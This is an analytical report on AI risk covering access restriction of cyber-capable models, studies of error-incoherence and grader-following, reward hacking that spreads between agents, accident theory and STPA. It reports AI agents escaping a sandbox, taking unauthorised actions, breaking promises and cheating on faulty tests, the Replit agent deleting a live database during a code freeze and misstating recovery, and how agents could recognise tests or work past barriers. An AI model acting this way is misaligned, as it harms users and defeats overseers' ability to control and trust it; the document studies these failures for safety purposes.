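In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against relying on restriction. They call the policy nonproliferation, after efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and object that it relies on a single chokepoint. For nuclear weapons, the chokepoint is enriched uranium. Although it is hard to obtain, enforcement has still taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. AI has no equivalent material, its main techniques are well known, and rivals can match the best models within months.

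To keep an AI ability scarce for longer, a government would need stronger and stronger measures. It would have to restrict open-weight models and public access to capable closed ones, probably through licences that gave officials continuing control over what companies and researchers could release. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the policy could collapse, and the damage would be worse in a society that had not prepared other defences. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb an attack and recover from it.

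The essay's main precedent is software that finds flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited most because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. The precedent has limits, which the essay partly concedes. Attackers had a large advantage for a time early in the internet's history, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

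In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that AI will probably change the economy slowly but is much more worried about its dangers. Thompson argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because models gain some abilities that their developers did not expect. In his view, this would justify "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan object that he does not specify which restrictions would be acceptable, and that without a stated limit, demands for government control will keep growing as models improve.

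Much of this disagreement depends on whether defenders can prepare for an ability before a model has it. With software flaws they often can, because a correct repair protects against attackers using any model. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about biological weapons. An attacker with a model's advice still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA now. Thompson's argument is stronger for abilities that nobody has predicted, because holding a model back for a while may be the only way to find out what needs defending.

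Even a lead of a few months matters a great deal if someone funds enough engineers to use it for repairs. Suppose a company's software has 300 serious flaws and its engineers can repair 60 a month. If attackers get a powerful model immediately, they can look for all 300. A three-month delay leaves 120, and a five-month delay leaves none. If volunteers maintain a program with the same number of flaws and can repair only five a month, 270 remain after six months. Mozilla's experience resembles the first case, and the open-source results resemble the second. Repairs to a browser or an operating system also protect all of its users, not only the organisation that had access to the model.

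Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this reply. They think testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and that restricting access might help in the short run, but they object to treating restriction as the main defence. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Tom Uren (2026) goes further and argues that it is already too late to keep powerful hacking tools from criminals. That may be true of the abilities Mythos had in April, but when a new model can do something earlier ones could not, there is again time to restrict access to that ability.

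### Who decides, and who is left out

Restriction also gives power to whoever chooses the users. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a few companies and American agencies could end up controlling the most useful technology, and that officials could use safety rules to punish companies they dislike. The June order followed a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Claude. The timing does not show that the order was a punishment, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which made it hard for outsiders to rule that out.

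The order also separated users by nationality, which is a poor guide to who needs a model for defence. About 200 organisations had been using Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two American security companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept their access, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it. The same flawed software is used in many countries, so shutting out a European defender can leave Americans less safe too.

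In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Will Rinehart (2026) calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime", in which companies may release their models in principle but in practice must satisfy standards that officials devise in secret. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would answer much of this complaint. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

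The Economist's editorial warns that if regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power over everyone else. The public would also face a sudden jump in what the models could do when they were released. The editorial therefore recommends testing each model and releasing it in stages, first to trusted institutions. Elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept and leave the technical evaluation to specialists.

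Restriction can also distract a government from repairs. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, by $700 million. Officials might have wanted that cut even without the restriction, but it would weaken one of the agencies best placed to help hospitals and small towns make repairs while access is restricted.

### Approved users make mistakes too

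Vetting deals with misuse. An organisation that passes is probably honest and perhaps competent, but its software can still fail through error. CrowdStrike was among the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview. In July 2024 its update had crashed its customers' machines, although it had every reason to protect them. Britain's AI Security Institute is about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find, yet Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real organisations during the institute's tests.

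The split between Fable and Mythos shows the same limit. They share an underlying model, so restricting one does not correct a mistake that both would make on an ordinary task. Changing the model itself can help. In the weakened-sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 misused what it found outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 had. Anthropic had limited both Mythos models to selected users, so the restriction cannot explain the improvement.

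Restriction reduces complexity risk in one way, because fewer deployments mean fewer chances of an accident and usually fewer people exposed to one. If N organisations use a model and each has a probability p of a serious failure in a year, the expected number of failures a year is N × p. If p is one in 1,000, the expected number is 0.2 a year for 200 organisations, or one failure every five years on average, and 100 a year for 100,000 organisations.

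The total harm also depends on who the users are. Glasswing's members run browsers, cloud services and banks that many people rely on. If a failure at such an organisation hurt 1,000 times as many people as a failure at an ordinary business, the 200 restricted users would cause twice as much expected harm as the 100,000 ordinary ones. A developer that chooses its users for their importance may keep out criminals and still expose a large part of the public to errors.

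A small group of users also accumulates experience slowly. By the 3/p rule, 200 organisations would need 15 years without a serious failure to show that the yearly failure rate per organisation is below one in 1,000, far longer than any developer keeps a model in use. A cautious release therefore has to widen before anyone can be sure the model is reliable, and the developer needs a way to reverse the release if something goes wrong.

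A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can switch it off, even if it lets everybody use it. Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers by the day after the June order, and it could do the same if it discovered a dangerous fault. Customers who relied on the models would lose them just as quickly. With an open-weight model, the developer can only publish a corrected version. If hospitals ran their booking agents on downloaded copies, each hospital would have to learn of the fault and replace its copy, and some would probably keep using the old one.

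## Do AI systems fail like complicated machinery or like agents?

After developers switch off a faulty model, they still have to work out why it failed. Often the same damage could have come either from an error that served no purpose, like the one in CrowdStrike's update, or from the model pursuing a goal that its makers did not intend.

The models that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 could support either explanation. According to Schneier's *Latest Essays*, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model turns security flaws into working attacks. The company had put the models in a sandbox without internet access, but was running them without the filters that would normally stop them from hacking. The models got past one barrier after another to reach a result, as an agent would, but people had also combined a hacking task, missing filters and a flawed sandbox. In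 a Guardian article that month, Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan compared AI agents to the genies of folklore, which take their instructions literally, with disastrous results. In this comparison, the user sets the goal and the agent misinterprets it.

### Software, complex system or agent

Jason Crawford's *Four lenses on AI risks*, a Roots of Progress essay written before AI agents were in use, compares AI with several more familiar things. As software, AI will have bugs, some of which will appear only once people use it. As a complex system, it may resemble the financial system, which can seem stable and then collapse with little warning.

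An AI that acts as an agent raises what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which someone acting on another person's behalf may pursue their own aims instead. An employee who wants a large bonus can meet every target and still harm the company. Crawford adds that rules do not fully solve this, because some agents will learn to follow them and others will learn not to get caught. Crawford's last comparison, with a more advanced culture or species, is an extreme version of the same problem, in which the agent is far more powerful than the people it is supposed to serve.

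Crawford does not choose between these comparisons, and a single system could fit several of them, but they lead to different expectations. A bug does not change because engineers are looking for it, while an agent that has learned not to get caught may behave well whenever they are watching.

Some writers reject the comparison with software. They compare a trained model to a digital photograph, which people store and edit with software but don't debug when it comes out badly. The model is likewise a product of software, they argue, a huge set of numbers that no programmer chose. When a model misbehaves, the cause usually lies somewhere in its training data, but one person would need about 85,000 years to read FineWeb, a single widely used dataset. Developers can retrain the model until the behaviour stops in their tests, but a request that nobody tested may bring it back. These writers worry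 that people have learned from decades of using ordinary software to expect a patch for every bug.

They are right about repair, but a trained model can still fail through the kind of unforeseen interactions that concerned Perrow. Their argument does not support the agent view either, since a set of numbers that nobody understands may or may not produce goal-directed behaviour.

### Consistent errors and random ones

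People's mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* observes that language models' errors occur at seemingly random times and on any subject. If that is typical, it is evidence against the view that AI systems fail like agents, because a system with a goal of its own should err in a consistent direction.

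Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. Their research came out of a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result falls from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. They then defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

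error-incoherence = variance / error

The result lies between 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average.

Suppose two coding agents each attempt a task many times, and four tests check each attempt, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Agent A always fails the fourth test and passes the others. Agent B also fails one test per attempt, but which one is random. Both have an average error of 0.25. Agent A's results never vary, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. Agent B passes each test 75 per cent of the time, so its average score on each test is 0.25 below perfect. Its squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625, its variance is the remaining 0.1875, and its error-incoherence is 0.1875 / 0.25 = 0.75.

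Hägele and colleagues used this kind of calculation for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real software. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version that compares the probabilities a model gives to each answer, and two other versions gave similar results. The questions came from GPQA, which tests scientific reasoning, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. They also used questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to the prospect of being disconnected. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, generally with at least 30 samples per question.

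Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or the number of actions it took, on every kind of task. Harder questions usually take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer attempts.

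The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

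Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, but did not change the bias. Averaging only helps when the system can make several attempts before acting, so it cannot correct an email that an agent has already sent.

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. This conclusion doesn't cover badly chosen goals that developers do train for, which they think therefore deserve relatively more attention.

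### What the ratio leaves out

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique posted soon afterwards, objects that this technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. The ratio measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how much error there is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is hardly ever wrong, but it counts as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. The critique also calls the results on model size "mixed at best" and argues that the small models in the curve experiment failed because they lacked ability, so their failures are not evidence of what a capable system would try to do.

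The four-test example also suggests that error-incoherence cannot distinguish a rare but deliberate act from a rare slip. If an agent passes a single test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. An agent that ruined its work in exactly the same way in one run out of 100 would therefore score 0.99.

Consistent errors don't require a harmful goal either. CrowdStrike's update crashed the affected machines in the same way every time, so its error was all bias. The health-care model that used cost as a stand-in for illness systematically underestimated Black patients' needs.

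Other critics doubted that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent. Some questions may have several wrong answers that take a long argument to reach but only one that takes a short argument. The questions themselves would then make any model's answers vary more on long attempts. Splitting the attempts at the median length does not rule this out, because it compares long and short arguments about the same question.

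One of the paper's authors replied to the critique in the comments, agreeing that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for AI safety, especially for superintelligent systems. The author proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, apologised for the blog post, calling parts of it "sloppy", but defended the paper. He argued that a model whose errors are mostly variance is much better to have, because any wrong goal it pursues will differ from one run to the next, whereas a secretly scheming model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias.

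A model that schemes in most runs would be noticed, but one that schemes rarely, or only when nobody is measuring, could escape notice. Sohl-Dickstein has a better answer to the complaint that companies are already working hard to make models coherent, which is that they are working to reduce total error, and it is unclear which part of that error will shrink faster. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do. But the models in the study date from 2025 and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so this argument holds only if the trend has continued.

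### Models that side with their grader

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. They warned that where it does not, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the attempts. The model might learn to do the task well or to do whatever the grader rewards, and its behavior looks the same in both cases until the grader rewards the wrong thing.

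*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its users or the grader that rewards it. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one programming style and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks. If the model follows users, its style should shift towards the one attributed to users, and if it follows the grader, towards the one attributed to the grader.

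The researchers kept the grader's preference out of the instructions because a capable model might have recognised that as a test. They gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might assume users wanted the same thing. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open-weight model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, though on three of four sets of tasks the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

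They then applied it to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later stages followed the grader more than earlier ones did when the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the model's preference between them changed much less across stages. The increase in following the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

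In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the job finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
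|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks honest or dishonest depending on what it has learned about the grader. If keeping the promise counts as a pass, the formula for a single pass-or-fail test gives an error-incoherence (the share of variance in its error) of 0.13 in one condition and 0.91 in the other, although the model tends to do what the grader rewards in both. Error-incoherence therefore cannot be used to tell whether a model has a consistent aim unless testers also vary what that aim would lead it to do.

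This is much closer to evidence of agency than a repeated mistake is, because the behaviour changed to serve the same end. But the researchers altered the models by training them on false documents, and the o3 versions were not the one OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a model might follow the grader in programming but not in conversation. Their method also does not show whether a model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

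The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Hägele and colleagues expected fewer failures from goals that appear without anyone training for them, and thought that goals training rewards by mistake deserved more concern. Doing what the grader rewards is one of these mistakenly rewarded goals.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Both studies tested models one at a time, but a serious failure may need several models. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* imagines such a failure in July 2028. A small bug takes down a major internet provider, and companies' AI agents respond by renting servers from its rivals. The rivals' agents mistake the rush for a cyberattack and shut out new customers. Companies switch to their own machines, demand for electricity jumps, and the power companies' agents impose blackouts. Self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances. Every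 agent in the story does what its owner wanted. The result is a normal accident in Perrow's sense, in a system whose parts are agents.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a simpler chain of events in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could therefore pass the test only by cheating, while an honest agent would fail it or report it.

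Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their work. An automatic check marked a program in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, 33 per cent cheated, even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence and an empty record, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents not given the sentence, 4 cheated.

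Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
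| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy accepted cheats. They may treat the acceptance as permission, or the cheat may simply show them a method that works. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, which supports the first explanation. But 68 per cent is still high, which supports the second. When an AI reviewer took over the labelling, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

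Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after those rounds. In smaller teams, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label.

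These results fit the machinery view. The model had the same parameters in the experiments where it rarely cheated and in those where it nearly always did. The experiments differed in the model's surroundings, namely a faulty test, an automatic label and a shared record. A shared record is normally useful, and a single faulty test would have misled few agents working alone. Testing one agent at a time would have missed most of the problem, much as checks on CrowdStrike's separate parts missed the mismatch between them.

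They also depend on what each agent does when it has the chance to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. In a team of such agents, the record and labels would have been the same, but cheating would not have spread. The difference may not hold for all of the developer's models, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

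It is less clear that the cheating agents had a lasting goal. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate fell to 39 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The tendency seems to have depended heavily on what the agent could see at the time. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it is uncertain how often such chains start in ordinary work.

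### Telling the two apart

The evidence rules out a general answer. Some errors vary from run to run and serve no known purpose, while at least one training run produced models that followed the grader's preferences even when those changed. Researchers have measured both kinds of failure under artificial conditions, and few real incidents come with the comparisons needed to classify them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had usually worked around restrictions instead of stopping, which suggests a persistent aim of finishing the task. But a list of incidents cannot show what the models would have done if finishing had brought no reward.

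One system can fail both like machinery and like an agent. Suppose the hospital's booking agent learned in training that full scanners earn a high score, and that it sometimes misreads dates. Staff collect 100 harmful postponements and rerun each one several times on a copy of the records. In 30 cases the agent usually makes a different booking, which points to random error. In the other 70 it postpones the same patient every time. The staff then retrain a copy of the agent so that an empty scanner no longer lowers its score. If 50 of the 70 postponements disappear, the agent was probably making them to keep the scanners full. The remaining 20 may occur because the hospital's records mark urgent scans as routine, which would have led even a clerk with no interest in full scanners to postpone them.

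## Which of these tools suit risks that come from complexity?

The hospital's staff could sort the booking agent's harmful postponements by cause because they had 100 cases and a copy of the agent to rerun. People usually have to choose safeguards before anything has gone wrong, so they don't know whether a failure will come from an unlucky combination of parts or from a goal the system has learned. Theorists of industrial accidents have argued for forty years about how to deal with unlucky combinations.

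### Perrow's advice

Charles Perrow thought society should abandon some systems. Ohio University's review of his book *Normal Accidents* describes the chart behind this advice, which plots each system's potential for catastrophe against the cost of the alternatives. Perrow would abandon systems that could cause a catastrophe and are cheap to replace, and he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in this group. He would restrict systems that are somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace, such as some shipping and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control and mining.

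Where a general-purpose AI model belongs on this chart depends on what people connect it to, because that affects how much harm it could do. The booking agent belongs with the systems to tolerate and improve, but the same model with authority to launch missiles would belong with those to abandon, since military officers can already do that job.

Perrow doubted that engineers could make the most dangerous systems safe enough, partly because each added safety device is one more part that can interact with the others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recounts an example. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. CrowdStrike's Falcon, which caused the 2024 outage, was also added for protection.

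These cases show that a safety device can do harm, but not that it usually does more harm than good. The physical interlocks on the Therac-20 radiotherapy machine were also added parts, and they protected patients from a software error. An interlock that can only stop a beam has few ways to interfere with anything else, whereas Falcon ran inside the kernel and could crash the whole computer.

Perrow's other reason for pessimism was that operators face two demands, and he thought no organisation could meet both well. Improvising is dangerous in a tightly coupled plant, so operators have to follow procedures that engineers have worked out centrally. But when something happens that the procedures do not cover, operators have to think and act for themselves.

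### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, on what they called high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems for long periods with very few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, which they considered to have the least stable environment of any activity they had examined.

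An aircraft carrier's crew seems to escape Perrow's dilemma. The ship has a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues report in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that at least three people share control over the setting of the arresting gear, which stops a landing aircraft. The Berkeley group found similar habits among air traffic controllers and concluded that technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and close attention to small problems could keep even very hazardous systems safe.

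The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had spent heavily on safety and there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Sagan still found a long series of near misses. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was linked to other bases, and at one in Wisconsin faulty wiring triggered the signal for fighters carrying nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

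Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses can be read as evidence that the military came close to disaster or that its defences held. The absence of accidental detonations is also inconclusive. If each year counts as a separate trial, the 3/p rule implies that about 80 years without one show only that the yearly chance was probably below one in 27.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

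Nancy Leveson helped test N-version programming and investigated the Therac-25. *High reliability organizations* (2019) observes that she studies the same kind of accident as Perrow but is more confident that engineers can prevent it. Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow and the Berkeley group both assume accidents start with something that fails, whereas software accidents often start with parts that all work.

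Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the spacecraft extended its legs during descent, the sensors gave a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The software interpreted the signal as a touchdown, following the instructions its programmers had been given, and shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs, software and engines all met their requirements. Backup copies of the software would have shut off the engines too.

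Leveson and colleagues therefore separate reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety depends on how the parts work together, so nobody can judge it by examining one part at a time. They also argue that risk depends on how a particular system is designed, not on which industry it belongs to. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept wide gaps between aircraft, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Perrow partly agreed, citing air traffic control as a complex system that people had simplified.

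They criticise the Berkeley group more harshly. The organisations it studied had nearly complete technical knowledge of their work, and their equipment changed slowly. Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes in almost 75 years of carrier aviation. This is consistent with what Rochlin and colleagues wrote about instability, since the weather can change by the minute while procedures stay the same for years. AI developers have neither advantage, because their models are opaque and frequently replaced.

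The sailor's power to abort a landing is also a special case, because the aircraft can safely fly on over empty sea. At a busy airport, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Letting any employee stop an AI agent likewise works only if the agent can be stopped safely. Pausing an agent that drafts reports does no harm, but pausing one that runs a hospital's schedule may leave patients without appointments.

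Dulac and colleagues say that Perrow considered only redundancy and overlooked the other ways to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, remove unneeded complexity, loosen the coupling or shape plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Many of these measures make a system simpler. Some work even without a full list of the possible causes of an accident. A shipbuilder, for example, can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

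### STPA in steps

Leveson's method for finding dangerous interactions, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. A person or program gives commands, receives information about their effects, and acts on an understanding of the situation that may be wrong. The table applies STPA's steps to the hospital's booking agent.

| Step | What the analysts do | Booking agent |
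|---|---|---|
| Losses | List outcomes that people will not accept | A tumour spreads while a patient waits |
| Hazards | Describe situations that could lead to a loss | An urgent scan has no early date |
| Control structure | Draw who or what gives each command, and what information comes back | The agent moves bookings, relying on the records system to show which are urgent |
| Unsafe control actions | Find the conditions in which each command would be dangerous | The agent postpones an urgent scan that no specialist has reviewed |
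| Causes | Work out how this could happen | The records mark every unreviewed scan as routine |
| Constraints | Write rules that prevent it | No unreviewed scan may move twice without a doctor's approval |

To find unsafe control actions, the analysts consider four possibilities for each command. It might never come, come when it should not, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or last too long. This analysis can find the problem even if nothing in the hospital breaks, whereas a search for faulty components would have missed it.

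Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to AI agents in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells colleagues why. No attacker is involved, and the agent needs to read the calendar, change it and send email to do its job.

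The researchers first identified what each affected person would want, such as privacy for the user and prompt notice for the colleagues, and treated the opposite of each as a loss. They then turned the resulting requirements into exact rules. Private details may not flow into an email to anyone not invited to the appointment, and the agent must email every invitee after each change. A separate program would check every action before the agent took it and ask the user only about doubtful cases, so enforcing the rules would not depend on the model following them.

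Doshi and colleagues checked the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems mathematically. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With the rules, it checked every sequence up to a set length and found no leaks, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The proof covers a small model of the system, and a working version would also need correct labels for which data is private. The researchers think the method suits agents with one narrow job, because it is hard to state exact requirements for a general-purpose agent.

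*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This doesn't show that STPA prevents accidents. The method gives analysts a systematic way to look for dangerous combinations, but they still have to imagine each one. Some analysts now use language models to help, which adds another system to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and finds several hazards, including a safety report being emailed before its errors are resolved.

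### Matching tools to risks

STPA helps engineers decide what to prevent, but they still have to choose the means. The next table rates how well six tools address complexity risk, agency risk and misuse. The ratings are judgements based on evidence about each tool, and they may not hold for every system.

| Tool | Complexity risk | Agency risk | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and approval | Fair: finds common faults but misses rare combinations | Weak: the system may act differently in a test | Fair: reveals dangerous abilities, but not who will use them |
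| Liability | Fair: pays victims and rewards care, whatever the cause | Fair: gives the maker a reason to take care, but does not deter the system | Weak: many attackers are hard to find or cannot pay |
| Human oversight | Fair: works if errors are visible and slow | Weak: the system may conceal what it is doing | Fair: staff can spot suspicious requests, but attackers can disguise them |
| Isolation | Strong: limits damage from faults nobody foresaw | Fair: works if the barrier withstands attempts to get through | Fair: limits what the program can reach, but not what a person does with its answers |
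| Access restriction | Weak: approved users have accidents too | Weak: the goal comes with the model, whoever uses it | Strong: keeps out most attackers until they have an equivalent |
| Resilience | Strong: aids recovery from many causes, if recovery is possible | Fair: the system may interfere with the means of recovery | Strong: a repaired flaw stops attackers using any model |

Access restriction is the most specialised tool in the table. It addresses people's intentions, so it does little about faults that nobody intends. Isolation and resilience suit risks from complexity best because neither requires anyone to predict the cause of a failure. Both are less useful against a system that pursues a goal.

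### When a system pursues a goal

Testing works only if a program behaves in trials as it does in ordinary use. Accidental faults do not depend on whether the program is being tested, though the inputs may differ. A system with a goal, however, may behave well because it recognises the trial. Suppose an agent recognises 95 per cent of trials and behaves perfectly in those, regardless of what it would do in real use. After 3,000 clean trials, its failure rate seems, by the 3/p rule, to be below one in 1,000. But only 150 of those trials, and the testers do not know which, show how the agent acts when it does not recognise a trial, so its failure rate in real use could be as high as one in 50.

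Barriers have to withstand deliberate escape attempts as well as accidents. Imagine two barriers that each let through one attempt in 100, independently of each other. A program that blunders into them will get past both at once about one time in 10,000. An agent that is trying to get out can find a way through one barrier in about 100 attempts, keep using it, and get through the other in about 100 more, so it needs about 200 attempts on average instead of 10,000. Each extra barrier of this kind makes an accidental escape 100 times less likely, but adds only about 100 attempts to a deliberate one.

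An agent that searches for a way past its controls leaves traces. If staff notice one failed attempt in 20, the chance that they miss all 198 failures in this example is about one in 26,000. Logs of blocked actions are therefore especially useful against agency risk, provided the agent cannot alter them and somebody responds to them. They are less useful for detecting an accident that happens on the only attempt.

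### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. The company's tools let people create software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

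When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent said it had panicked at empty query results. It also wrongly told him that the data was permanently lost. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that covered database changes.

The deletion could be a normal accident on a small scale. Replit used the same database for development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. A query came back empty. The agent had no access to the documentation on rollbacks, so on this diagnosis its false statement about recovery came from ignorance.

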